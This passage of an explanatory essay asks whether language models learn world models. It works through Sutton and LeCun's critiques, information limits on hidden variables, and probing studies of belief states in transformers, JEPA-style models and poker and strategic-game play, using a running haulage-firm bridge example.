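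A supporter of the compression argument can answer that the model doesn't have to learn about each bridge separately. A general ability to keep track of things helps it compress stories, recipes and delivery logs, and the small gains add up. That would explain why a model could track many familiar situations well and still lose track of the position in an unusual chess game. But the firm still couldn't be sure that the model tracks the situations described in the firm's messages.

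### Reading about actions and taking them

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the second argument in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a world model would let a system predict what will happen, whereas language models predict what a person would say. Language models, he said, learn from examples of what somebody did in a given situation. An agent that learns from experience does something, sees what follows and adjusts. Sutton thinks the agent acquires a transition model this way, using everything it senses, of which reward is only a small part.

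Patel objected that next-token prediction already works like this, since the network predicts a token, receives the real one and updates. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, which makes it the model's own action rather than the world's response to that action.

This describes a chatbot writing a reply better than it describes training. A transcript contains both sides of a conversation, so the network also has to predict how people respond to each other. A delivery log records what happened after each departure. But fixed text cannot show how the world responds to an action that the network chose. If the firm's dispatchers have only ever sent light loads over the bridge, their messages won't show what happens when a heavy load crosses, and a model that only reads them cannot arrange a trial. Alaswad and colleagues describe this as the difference between P(Y |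 X), how often Y accompanies X, and P(Y | do(X)), how often Y follows when someone brings X about.

Sutton also argues that language models cannot be surprised in any useful sense, because an unexpected event does not change them. Patel replied that they do adjust within a single text, as when a model abandons a failing approach to a mathematics problem and starts again. They are describing different kinds of change. A driver's report that the bridge has closed can change the model's activations, and therefore its next predictions, without changing its weights. That could be enough to route lorries this afternoon, but the model retains nothing from the report once it is no longer in the prompt.

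Sutton thinks learning has to continue because the world is too big for anyone to teach in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning the habits of particular clients and colleagues, which no general training could have included. General training also couldn't have included local conditions such as this morning's closure.

LeCun disagrees with Sutton here. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued at a conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all online text. One of his JEPA models, V-JEPA 2, was trained on a million hours of unlabelled video, and a later version added actions so that robots could plan with it. He advises other researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in most cases and plan with a learned model instead. Sutton's argument would apply equally to a model that only watched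 video and one that only read text.

### Three replies

Text often records what happened as well as what people think. In *Sutton's View*, the blogger yuanxue describes it as a trace left by people who have already explored the world. A language model asked what happens if you touch a boiling pot will answer that you will burn yourself. Sutton can call this a prediction of what a person would say, but people say it because it is true, so it also correctly predicts what would happen. The two predictions differ where people have been mistaken, have written nothing or have never tried the action. yuanxue accepts this limit, because people have explored only part of the world and a model trained on their records cannot gather more.

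Bender and Koller concede that a learner might get the meaning of Java from the unit tests in GitHub code, which give the output that a piece of code should produce for a given input. But they think this would work only if the learner's developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. It isn't obvious why a language model would need this help. The expected output is text that the model has to predict, so training rewards it for working out what the code does. Much ordinary writing contains similar pairs, such as a laboratory method followed by its measurements, or a driver's message that he took the bridge and arrived an hour late.

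Another reply is that many current models receive more than text written by people. They can take in images and the output of software tools, and developers train them on whether their answers succeed. Bender and Koller say their argument does not cover such systems. Marcus considers web search only a partial remedy, because a model may still fail to combine what it retrieves into a stable picture. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training on whether their answers were right. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical assumption but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world.

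The limits of one kind of input need not limit the architecture. *From Tokens to States* describes a gradual path from language models to predictors of states and actions. Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but that in the history of AI it has always turned out badly, perhaps because researchers become attached to that approach. That is a forecast about research, which a successful system could prove wrong.

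This reply is weakest against LeCun, who explicitly blames the architecture. As part of his evidence, he told Gamble that he spent about ten years trying to predict video pixel by pixel and essentially failed. Other developers are still pursuing image generation. Gamble mentions Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates a world frame by frame as a user moves through it. Realistic frames would not show that such a system predicts the effects of actions correctly, so the dispute over architecture remains open.

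### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that a model cannot know today's state of a bridge if nothing it receives depends on that state. They disagree about four less extreme cases:

- *Inferring hidden variables.* Supporters of the compression argument expect a good predictor to infer whatever affects its text, even if nobody names it. Critics expect many different states to leave the same traces. Several late lorries might mean that the bridge is closed, or that there is heavy traffic on the road to it.
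- *Surviving change.* If prediction produces a model of the underlying process, that model should still work after a rule or a route changes. If it produces a collection of habits that suit familiar text, performance should collapse, as it did for Kreinin when he played unusual chess moves.
- *Learning effects from observation.* Supporters point to the many actions and outcomes that people have recorded. Sutton thinks that an agent has to act for itself, while LeCun thinks that watching can teach it a great deal if the data are rich enough.
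- *Whether live access repairs the rest.* Patel expects language models to serve as the base for systems that learn from experience. Marcus doubts that tools can make up for the lack of a stable model, and Sutton and LeCun expect a different kind of system to win. For the haulage firm, the practical issue is whether a model that can check the bridge's status before each departure would also use the answer correctly.

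## What can be inferred about a variable that is never shown

Information theory sets a limit on what a language model can know about a hidden variable, whether its input contains weak evidence about that variable or none.

Let S be a hidden variable, X everything in the model's input and h the model's activations. The mutual information between S and X is

I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X).

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about S, in bits, before reading X, and H(S | X) is the average uncertainty after reading it. Mutual information is zero if X is unrelated to S, and equals H(S) if X always determines S.

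Once training has ended and the weights are fixed, the network computes h from X alone. Anyone who has X and the weights could compute h too, so h can't reveal anything about S that X doesn't. Therefore

I(S; h) ≤ I(S; X).

This is a case of the data processing inequality, and it holds for networks of every size. A larger network may lose less of the information in its input, but it can't exceed the limit. A better probe can't either, because a probe computes its answer from h.

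The haulage firm's model still needs the weights it learned in training to interpret today's messages. But those weights are the same whether the bridge is open or closed today, so they can't show which it is.

Mutual information also counts information that is very hard to extract. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, even if nobody can factor it. A network may do some of the extraction, such as by combining clues from twenty messages into one direction in its activations. A linear probe can therefore do better on the activations than on the raw text without exceeding the limit set by mutual information.

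### Two reports of a traffic jam

Suppose that no message mentions the bridge, but drivers report traffic jams. A driver reports a jam with probability 0.8 if the bridge is closed and 0.2 if it is open, since jams have other causes. After one such report, the chance that the bridge is closed rises from 0.1 to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31.

A second, independent report raises the chance of a closure to 0.64. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so they go from 1:9 to 4:9 and then to 16:9. A message about invoices is equally likely whether or not there is a closure, so it would leave the chance at its starting value of 0.1.

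Two reports are independent if, once the bridge's state is known, one doesn't make the other more likely. Reports from two drivers in the same queue aren't independent, because a single accident could explain both. If the second driver only repeats what the first one said, the chance stays at 0.31. A model that treats every report as new evidence will be too confident.

In this example, the uncertainty about the bridge before any message arrives is H(0.1) = 0.47 bits. A message from one driver who always reports whether there is a jam reduces it by 0.10 bits on average, and messages from two independent drivers reduce it by 0.19. With two drivers, the best possible guess is right on 92.8% of days, compared with 90% for always guessing "open". If a probe read the bridge's state with 99% accuracy from a network that received only these two messages, the test would have to contain a mistake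 or the text another clue.

With only one driver, the best guess is "open" even after a report of a jam, so the report doesn't improve accuracy. It does improve the probability estimate, and the firm may well want to send an urgent load by the detour when the chance of a closure is 31%.

### Belief states

After one report of a jam, the correct belief state is 0.69 for "open" and 0.31 for "closed". There is a general rule for updating it when a hidden Markov model produces the observations. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then the belief after seeing x is

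η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The top multiplies the old belief by the probability of what just happened, and the bottom is the total probability of seeing x, which makes the new probabilities add up to one.

For the bridge, the table for "jam" has 0.2 and 0.8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying (0.9, 0.1) by this table gives (0.18, 0.08), and dividing by the total, 0.26, gives (0.69, 0.31). The zeros are correct only if the bridge can't open or close between reports. If it can, older reports count for less.

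### A fractal in the activations

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network trained only to predict the next token represents belief states. The main example was Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state is most likely to emit one particular token but can emit any of the three, so no sequence reveals the state for certain.

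Suppose that at each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits its new state's most likely token 60% of the time and each of the other two tokens 20% of the time. An observer who starts with no evidence and sees A should assign the three states probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Seeing a second A would change these to about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while seeing B would change them to about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

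Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues could calculate this fractal from the process alone and then look for it in the network.

The researchers trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to the three correct probabilities. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it held when they fitted the map on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

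In Mess3, belief states and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a network that represented only the next-token probabilities would show the same fractal as one that represented the belief states. A second process, called Random-Random-XOR, avoids this ambiguity. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through has to work out which bits are random. The observer can be in 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit.

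The network represented these belief states differently from one another. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the researchers had to combine the activations of all the layers to recover it.

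Shai and colleagues explain why training on the next token can produce this result. Two belief states can give the same 50/50 prediction for the next bit but different predictions for the bit after it. If the network discarded the difference between them, its later predictions would be worse, so training favors preserving every distinction that affects any future token.

The processes in these experiments had only three to five hidden states, and the researchers read the network's activations without editing them. They also didn't test whether the network computes its beliefs by Bayesian updating. Good prediction doesn't require a linear representation, because someone has built a network by hand that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without one.

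### How attention approximates the update

The update rule works step by step, with each belief depending on the one before. By contrast, attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, processes those tokens all at once and adds up a weighted contribution from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how small one-layer transformers get round this mismatch on Mess3.

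After attention, the activations form a fractal, but not the one that correct beliefs would form. The researchers found that it approximately follows

P(Sₜ) + Σₛ [P(Sₜ | xₛ) − P(Sₜ)],

where Sₜ is the present hidden state and the sum runs over the tokens xₛ seen so far. The formula starts from how common each state is and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only one observed. This counts overlapping evidence more than once. With the probabilities used above, a long run of As should raise the belief in A's state to 0.82, but the sum of corrections reaches 0.93. The next part of the network, which works on each position separately, then bends the fractal into nearly the correct shape.

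The theory also predicts that a token's influence shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x at every step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. In the example the factor is 0.55, and the trained networks' attention weights declined at about this rate. When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, because the process tends to leave its current state and a token becomes evidence against that state one step later. Attention weights can't be negative, and networks with one attention head did worse. With two heads, one could handle the positive contributions and the other the negative ones, and the networks again produced the predicted pattern.

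This method can't account for Random-Random-XOR, where an earlier bit on its own carries no information about the present hidden state. The separate corrections are therefore all zero, so the network must combine earlier bits in some other way.

### Belief states in general language models

All these networks were trained on the process whose states they had to infer. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available language models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, without training them further. Each prompt was a sequence from one of 40 hidden Markov models, written as a 20,000-letter string of F, Q and V. Three of the four kinds of process were new, so the language models had probably never seen them. To predict well, a language model had to infer from the prompt both how the process behaved and which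 state it was in.

The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the later part of each sequence recovered the belief states, and the best R² for each combination of model and process was between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four kinds of process, the probes recovered more about the belief states than the next-letter probabilities could explain.

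Balcells and colleagues then edited the activations at the last ten positions to represent a different belief state, and the models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect.

Probes scored surprisingly well even on sequences of independent letters, for every kind of process but one, so part of the high R² doesn't come from tracking a hidden state. The models also predicted less well than their activations would allow. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. The edits usually changed both the next-letter probabilities and the rest of the belief, and the researchers could not establish whether the rest affects later predictions.

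The result makes it plausible that a general language model could combine the haulage firm's jam reports into a belief about the bridge. But each model in the experiment received thousands of observations of a single process and nothing else, whereas the firm's messages might mention a jam once a week.

A realistic world also has too many hidden states to list. Ten bridges that can each be open or closed have 1,024 joint states, but if the bridges are independent, ten probabilities are enough to describe a belief about all of them. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to two agents that respond to each other, as players do in poker. It proves that if the belief about the pair starts as a product of two separate beliefs, it stays a product after every update. Transformers trained on such exchanges developed separate linear representations of the two beliefs.

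### States that lead to the same text

Training may give a network no incentive to represent everything it could know within the information limit. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) writes the probability of any future string w, given the text so far, as ηT⁽ʷ⁾**1**, where T⁽ʷ⁾ is the product of the tables for the tokens in w. If two belief states η give the same value for every possible w, they are predictively equivalent, and a network can treat them as one and still predict perfectly.

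Suppose a driver's message says whether a flood or a repair crew has closed the bridge. If the cause does not change the probability of any later message, storing it does not improve the model's predictions, even though the input stated it. The model does benefit from storing the fact that the bridge is closed, because the closure affects arrival times.

The model might keep the cause anyway, since discarding it wouldn't improve predictions. Keeping details is more useful for a general language model than for one trained only on the firm's messages, because ordinary text may include questions about almost anything. But the firm can't infer from good predictions that the model has kept a detail that never affected them.

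Changing the training objective may not help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes training a transformer to predict both the next token and its own next internal state, so that it learns a "belief state". The paper defines this as any summary of the past that predicts future tokens as well as the whole past does. This definition is broader than the one used here, and a summary can meet it without distinguishing a flood from a repair crew.

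### What models keep when they have a goal

*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) studies which parts of a described world a language model represents while it carries out a task. In the paper's test, REPLACE, the model reads a description of a row of containers with objects in them and must give the steps that would produce a different arrangement. It can move left or right, pick up an object or put one down.

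They sorted the facts about this world by the task each one is needed for. To predict the result of any sequence of steps, a model needs to know the contents of every container, but not the containers' names. To judge how good each possible step is, it needs fewer facts, such as its own location, the objects within reach and the places it still has to visit. If it only has to choose the best next step, it needs to know which object to handle next and where that object is.

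The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 completed 3% of the tasks before extra training and 88% after training on 10,000 examples. The researchers trained probes on its activations at the last token, from which it generates the next step. The probes' scores run from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect recovery.

| Fact about the described world | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
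| Where the next object to handle is | 18 | 92 |
| Which object to handle next | 12 | 80 |
| The model's own location | 17 | 98 |
| Objects within reach | 44 | 91 |
| Contents of every container | 4 | 8 |
| Names of the containers | 21 | 18 |

Training greatly improved the recovery of facts that help with the next steps and made little difference to the rest. Predictive equivalence would lead us to expect this, because only the plan is left to generate, and two arrangements that call for the same plan lead to the same tokens. When the researchers changed the task so that a previously irrelevant fact affected the goal, the trained models represented that fact too.

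However, the model still encoded the other facts. The probes scored 96 on the containers' contents and 100 on their names when they read the activations at the words for the objects and containers. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to carry every fact forward. Part of the 96 may come from the original description, since most objects don't move during a task. The researchers acknowledge that probing can't show that the model uses what the probes find.

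Li, Cao and Cheung argue that the network in the Othello experiments may represent only what it needs to choose a legal move. Most of an Othello board can be worked out from the set of legal moves, so such a network will still represent most of the board. Finding the board in its activations therefore doesn't show that the network tends to model the world in general.

Suppose the haulage firm trains its model to write routing orders, and the right order is "take the detour" both when the bridge is closed and when it is open but badly jammed. The model could give perfect orders without distinguishing the two cases. If a manager asked whether an ambulance could get across, the model's record on routing would be no reason to trust its answer.

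### Limits on LeCun's alternative

JEPA, LeCun's alternative to language models, can take in camera images. Images raise the information limit if they show the bridge, but the inequality applies to them as much as to text. Even when the images contain the right information, a network may represent it in a form that doesn't correspond to the true variables. Researchers call this the identifiability problem.

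In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved under what conditions one version of the architecture, LeJEPA, avoids this problem. LeJEPA trains a network on pairs of related observations, such as successive video frames, and rewards it for representing both members of a pair similarly. A network could do that by giving every observation the same representation, so LeJEPA also requires the representations as a whole to follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with equal spread in every direction.

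The proof assumes that the world has N independent variables z, each with a Gaussian distribution. The network never sees z, only observations x = g(z), where g is some unknown and possibly complicated process such as a camera. Between the two observations, the variables change to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) ε,

where ε is random Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much stays the same. Let h(z) be the network's representation of the observation. Then the average squared distance between the two representations is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

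Curved functions of z are harder to predict from one observation to the next. If ρ is 0.9, the linear part of a function of z has a correlation of 0.9 between the two observations, the quadratic part 0.81 and the cubic part 0.73. Any curvature therefore moves the representations of the two observations further apart, on average.

This guarantee is stronger than any the language-model experiments provide, but it depends on the assumptions. A second theorem shows that, among worlds with independent variables, steady statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian variables allow this kind of guarantee. A variable with two values, such as whether a bridge is open or closed, is not Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues argue that important variables often combine many small influences and so tend to be roughly Gaussian, but they call this and their other reasons for the assumption "arguments rather than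 evidence".

In artificial worlds that met the assumptions, the researchers recovered up to 2,048 variables with an R² above 0.999. They also trained models on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles at random from a Gaussian process, R² reached 0.95. An arm performing a task doesn't visit its possible positions in the way the theorem requires. When the images came from such an arm, the true angles never explained more than half of the variation in the representation, although linear readouts could still recover each angle with an R² of about 0.8 in the best case.

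Even when the theorem holds, the rotation Q remains unknown. If the two variables are the water level and the wind speed at the bridge, the network's first number might be their sum and its second their difference, each divided by √2. Someone with labelled examples can fit a linear probe to recover both variables. Planning also works if the score of each outcome depends only on distances, which a rotation doesn't change. But a controller that adjusts one of the network's numbers will change the network's estimates of both water level and wind speed.

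*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distribution of the representations can't reveal this rotation, because a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction looks the same however it is rotated. The paper's method instead uses which parts of the observation each variable affects. The water level might change one set of pixels and the wind another, so a mixture of the two would change both. Choosing the rotation in which each number affects as few pixels as possible recovers the original variables, apart from their order and signs. The proof requires that the effects of different variables don't cancel out and that no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels. The sets may overlap, but the method can't separate two variables whose sets are identical.

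## What language models believe about hidden cards and opponents

A list of Othello moves determines the board, but the bets in a poker game are only evidence about the hidden cards. A network that tracks a poker game well should therefore have a belief state about those cards.

### A network trained on poker hands

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) looked for a belief of this kind. They simulated more than two million hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and everyone shares up to five face-up cards. The simulated players differed in how readily they raised, called and bluffed. The researchers then trained a network with the design of GPT-2's base version to fill in tokens removed from transcripts of these hands.

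The first probes predicted the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a nonlinear probe about 98%. The private and shared cards fully determine the rank, so this result, like the one for the Othello board, involves no uncertainty.

For the second test, Kamel and colleagues hid all the private cards except player one's and trained a nonlinear probe to predict player one's chance of winning, which they had estimated by simulation. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with those estimates, accounting for about 35% of the variation. The team takes this as a sign that the network represents uncertainty in the game.

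A probe's success at predicting a player's chance of winning is weak evidence that the network has a belief about the opponents' cards, because that chance depends heavily on the player's own cards, which the network could see. Against one unknown hand, a pair of aces wins about 85% of the time, and a seven and a two of different suits wins about 35%. A probe could pick up much of that difference without any information about the opponents.

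The signal was also strongest in the earliest layers, before the network has had many layers in which to combine the cards with the betting. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers keep only what helps to predict tokens. But a belief about the opponents' cards should help to predict their bets, so by that explanation later layers should keep it too.

The nonlinear probe is also a problem, because it can compute the strength of a hand itself. The paper proves that the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief state. If the activations contained that belief state in linear form, a linear probe should be able to read the chance of winning from them. The paper does not compare its results with those from an untrained network or from a probe that receives only the visible cards.

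A better test would keep player one's cards and the shared cards the same and change only the betting. If an opponent who had been cautious suddenly raised, the decoded chance of winning should usually fall. Kamel and colleagues describe plans to probe the model's beliefs about which hands an opponent might hold and to edit those beliefs, but they report neither experiment.

### Two ways to choose badly

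A correct belief is useful to the haulage firm only if it affects the model's routing orders. Suppose that a lorry loses five hours if it finds the bridge closed, and that the detour always adds one hour. After one driver's report of a jam, the chance of a closure is 31%. Taking the bridge then costs 0.31 × 5 = 1.5 hours on average, so the detour is better. If the driver reports no jam, the chance is 2.7% and the bridge is better. Choosing this way costs an average of

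0.26 × 1 + 0.74 × 0.027 × 5 = 0.36 hours

per lorry, since the driver reports a jam on 26% of days. Always taking the bridge costs 0.50 hours.

A model might fail to save those 0.14 hours because it underestimates the chance of a closure. If it puts the chance at 15% after a jam, the bridge appears to take only 0.75 hours on average. Alternatively, its activations might contain the correct 31% while it still orders every lorry over the bridge, in which case the firm would see the same orders.

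In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) use probes to separate these failures. Their observation-belief gap is the difference between a hidden variable's true value and the model's belief about it. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect reasoner can't be certain about the bridge after one report. Their belief-action gap is the failure to turn a belief into the best available action.

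They tested three openly available models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, on three games:

- *Repeated matrix games.* Two players choose action A or B at the same time, and a table gives the points each receives. The opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities, which the model can estimate only from earlier rounds.
- *A larger version of Kuhn poker.* Three players each receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20. They bet for up to three rounds, and the highest card among the players who have not folded wins.
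- *The Chameleon.* Three of four players know which of 16 listed words is the secret one. The fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. A chameleon they catch can still win by guessing the word.

Each prompt contained the rules, the history of play and a request for an action. The researchers fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose. They call any information a probe can recover an "internal belief", whether or not the model uses it. They also asked the models directly for the same information.

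### What the models represent and what they state

The researchers tested the probes on 800 matrix games, 400 hands of poker and about 230 games of The Chameleon, none of which were used to train the probes. The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of the five tasks.

| Game | Variable | What the prompt contains | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | How often the opponent plays A | Evidence from earlier moves | Probe |
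| Matrix games | The Nash equilibrium | Enough to calculate it | Probe |
| Kuhn poker | An opponent's card | Evidence from bets | Probe |
| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | Evidence from clues | Probe |
| The Chameleon | The secret word | Evidence from clues | Model's statement |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The payoffs determine it, so it isn't a hidden variable in the way a card is.

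Sobotka and colleagues could not train an ordinary probe for the secret word, so they compared the activations with the model's own vector for each possible word. This method is cruder, which may explain the exception.

They also checked whether the probes had done the inference themselves. A linear model given only the information in the prompt, not the activations, estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did. That strategy is close to a count of past moves, so the probe's success there is weak evidence that the language models had inferred it. The same linear model was near chance on the Nash equilibrium and on identifying which of two types of opponent it faced. The language models had therefore done some of the inference on those two tasks.

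Comparing the probes with the models' statements is less fair, because a matrix-game probe was trained on about 2,600 games labelled with the right answer, while the language model received no extra training before it answered. The probe could learn how the activations relate to the truth in these particular games, including any consistent error the model makes. The result therefore shows that the activations contain information missing from the answers, but it doesn't show that the model could easily have stated that information.

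### Longer inferences and longer games

Sobotka and colleagues made the inference harder by telling the models that the opponent was one of two types. In the easiest version, the prompt gave each type's probability of playing A. In the next version, each type played differently in rounds labelled red and blue, so the model had to keep separate estimates. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, and the model had to derive the strategies from them.

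The larger models' accuracy was above 75% in the easiest version but fell below 65% with red and blue rounds. In the hardest version, it levelled off or fell further, sometimes almost to chance.

The researchers acknowledge that the versions differ in more than the number of steps. The paper's example prompts show how much this might matter. In the easiest prompt, one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, so after 15 rounds a perfect reasoner would identify the type correctly 92% of the time.

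In the hardest example, the model earns 3.7 or 9.1 points for playing A against the first type, depending on whether the opponent plays A or B, and 8.5 or 4.2 points for playing B. At equilibrium, the opponent plays A with a probability q that makes the model's two actions worth the same:

3.7q + 9.1(1 − q) = 8.5q + 4.2(1 − q).

This gives q = 0.51, and the same calculation gives 0.70 for the second type. These strategies are so close that even a perfect reasoner would be right only 78% of the time after 15 rounds. Some of the decline in the hardest version may therefore come from weaker evidence.

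A lack of evidence doesn't explain the earlier drop as well. In the example with coloured rounds, one type plays A in 82% of red rounds and the other in 5%, so a perfect reasoner would almost always identify the type after 15 rounds. There the models seem to have had trouble combining facts in the prompt.

Long games caused a different problem. In the bridge example, every independent report of a jam multiplies the odds of a closure by four, whether it is the first report or the tenth. In the same way, an opponent's move a should change the log of the odds between types z and z′ by

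log [π_z(a) / π_z′(a)],

where π_z(a) is the probability that type z makes the move. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between this correct change and the change in the decoded belief. By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation had dropped to less than half of its initial value. In the other two games this happened by the third turn.

Llama's decoded beliefs at first changed by about the right amount, but later changed less than the evidence justified. For example, a late report of a jam might double the odds of a closure when it should quadruple them, which is half the correct change in log odds.

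The probes may cause part of this decline. Moving from 99% to 99.9% certainty multiplies the odds by about ten, but it hardly improves the score of a probe that already predicts the right type. Training therefore does little to make the probe distinguish these two levels of certainty. But the beliefs the models stated also drifted from Bayes' rule, and a faulty probe can't explain that.

Llama's internal record of the opponent's moves was also uneven. In round 15, probes quickly learned to recover the opponent's first and latest moves, but were slowest to learn the ones in the middle. An opponent might exploit this by making unusual moves halfway through a game, although the researchers did not test this.

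### Does the belief affect the action?

Sobotka and colleagues then edited the activations by adding a multiple of the probe's direction. For example, they tried to make the model represent a stronger card in an opponent's hand. They compared the model's choices after the edit with its choices in a game where the opponent actually had a stronger card and bet accordingly.

In the matrix games, the edit moved the model's choices towards the target in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, gpt-oss stayed at about chance. The edits also failed in The Chameleon, but there the researchers used the cruder readout of the secret word. These effects are much weaker than those of editing the board in Othello-GPT.

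A weak effect has two possible explanations. The model may represent the opponent's strategy accurately but use it poorly, or it may choose its action from other activations that the edit barely changes. Sobotka and colleagues count both as a belief-action gap, because in both cases the model does not exploit accurate information that is available. Their definition is consistent, but it makes "belief" mean information that a linear probe can find. If a belief must help determine what a system does, then under the second explanation the probe has not found the model's belief.

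The opponent-type experiment gives some support to the second explanation. The larger models chose the best action most often in the hardest version, where decoded beliefs about the opponent's type were least accurate. They may have based their choices on the payoffs and past moves without first identifying the type.

The main evidence for the gap comes from calculating, without any edits, what a player would earn in 1,000 matrix games by always choosing the best action for the decoded belief. This player did better than the language model in about 95% of games. Llama achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and best responses to its decoded beliefs would have captured 96.2% of the rest.

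However, much of that improvement doesn't require any belief about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's sample prompt, action B scores 9.6 points and action A scores 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and B scores 7.9 and A scores 4.4 if the opponent plays B. If every opponent strategy is equally likely, a player who ignores the history and assumes that the opponent plays A half the time would achieve about 87% of the possible improvement over random play. This would close 79% of the gap between Llama's play and the best possible play. Knowledge of the opponent accounts only for the increase from 79% to about 96%.

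So Llama's low score mostly shows that it failed to act on a payoff table it was given. One cause was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best response, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, they gave B a much lower and more variable probability. The models still preferred the letter A when the researchers changed the order of the options.

Stating the decoded belief in the prompt changed the models' choices a great deal and weakened their preference for A, but it did not reliably raise their payoffs. Better information is therefore not enough to fix these models' play, at least when they must answer at once. The prompts told them to reply with only the action, so they could not compare the two actions in writing first.

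### Other models and other tests

The three models date from 2024 and 2025. Sobotka and colleagues found similar patterns in versions without the numerical compression they used to save memory and in versions not trained to follow instructions. Stronger commercial models are harder to study because their developers don't give outside researchers access to the activations, but the researchers could still compare a model's stated belief with its action. For GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the gap between the two largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. This suggests that better models will narrow the gap, though the comparison doesn't measure their internal beliefs.

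Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, made a similar comparison with three smaller models, of 12 to 14 billion parameters, in five games with hidden information. At each decision they asked for an action and, in a separate prompt, for the probability of each possible hidden state. They compared this stated belief b with the correct belief μ against an opponent who plays an almost perfect strategy. Their measure was the total variation distance,

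½ Σₓ |b(x) − μ(x)|,

which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one belief into the other. Without notes from earlier play, the models' average distances were 0.25 to 0.29. Stating equal probabilities for everything would have been worse, but the models closed only 16 to 29% of the gap between that and the correct belief.

The models' actions also had little to do with the beliefs they stated. They put 39 to 53% of their probability on a best response to the stated belief, compared with about 37% by chance. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where a good player would vary its action, the model always took the same action. Kingston and colleagues make no claim about activations, and they point out that the two prompts described the opponent differently, so the model might have acted on a belief that it didn't state.

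Writing down beliefs during play might help a model act on them later. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three agents based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet played Texas Hold'em in 100-hand sessions, five in each condition. Agents that could keep notes between hands described their opponents' habits and predicted their play, and they sometimes bluffed because they had written that an opponent would fold. Agents without notes showed no such opponent models. But Claude Sonnet also graded the agents, largely from their notes, so agents without notes had little chance of being credited with an opponent model.

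Of 56 descriptions of opponents in the notes, 55.4% were right about how the player differed from the others, not significantly better than chance for a two-way choice of direction. However, the more emphatic descriptions tended to be about players who differed more from the rest of the table. Every player was a copy of the same model, so there may have been few real differences to find. Lin and Hou suggest repeating the experiment with a mixture of models.

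## Whether a learned model survives changed rules or routes

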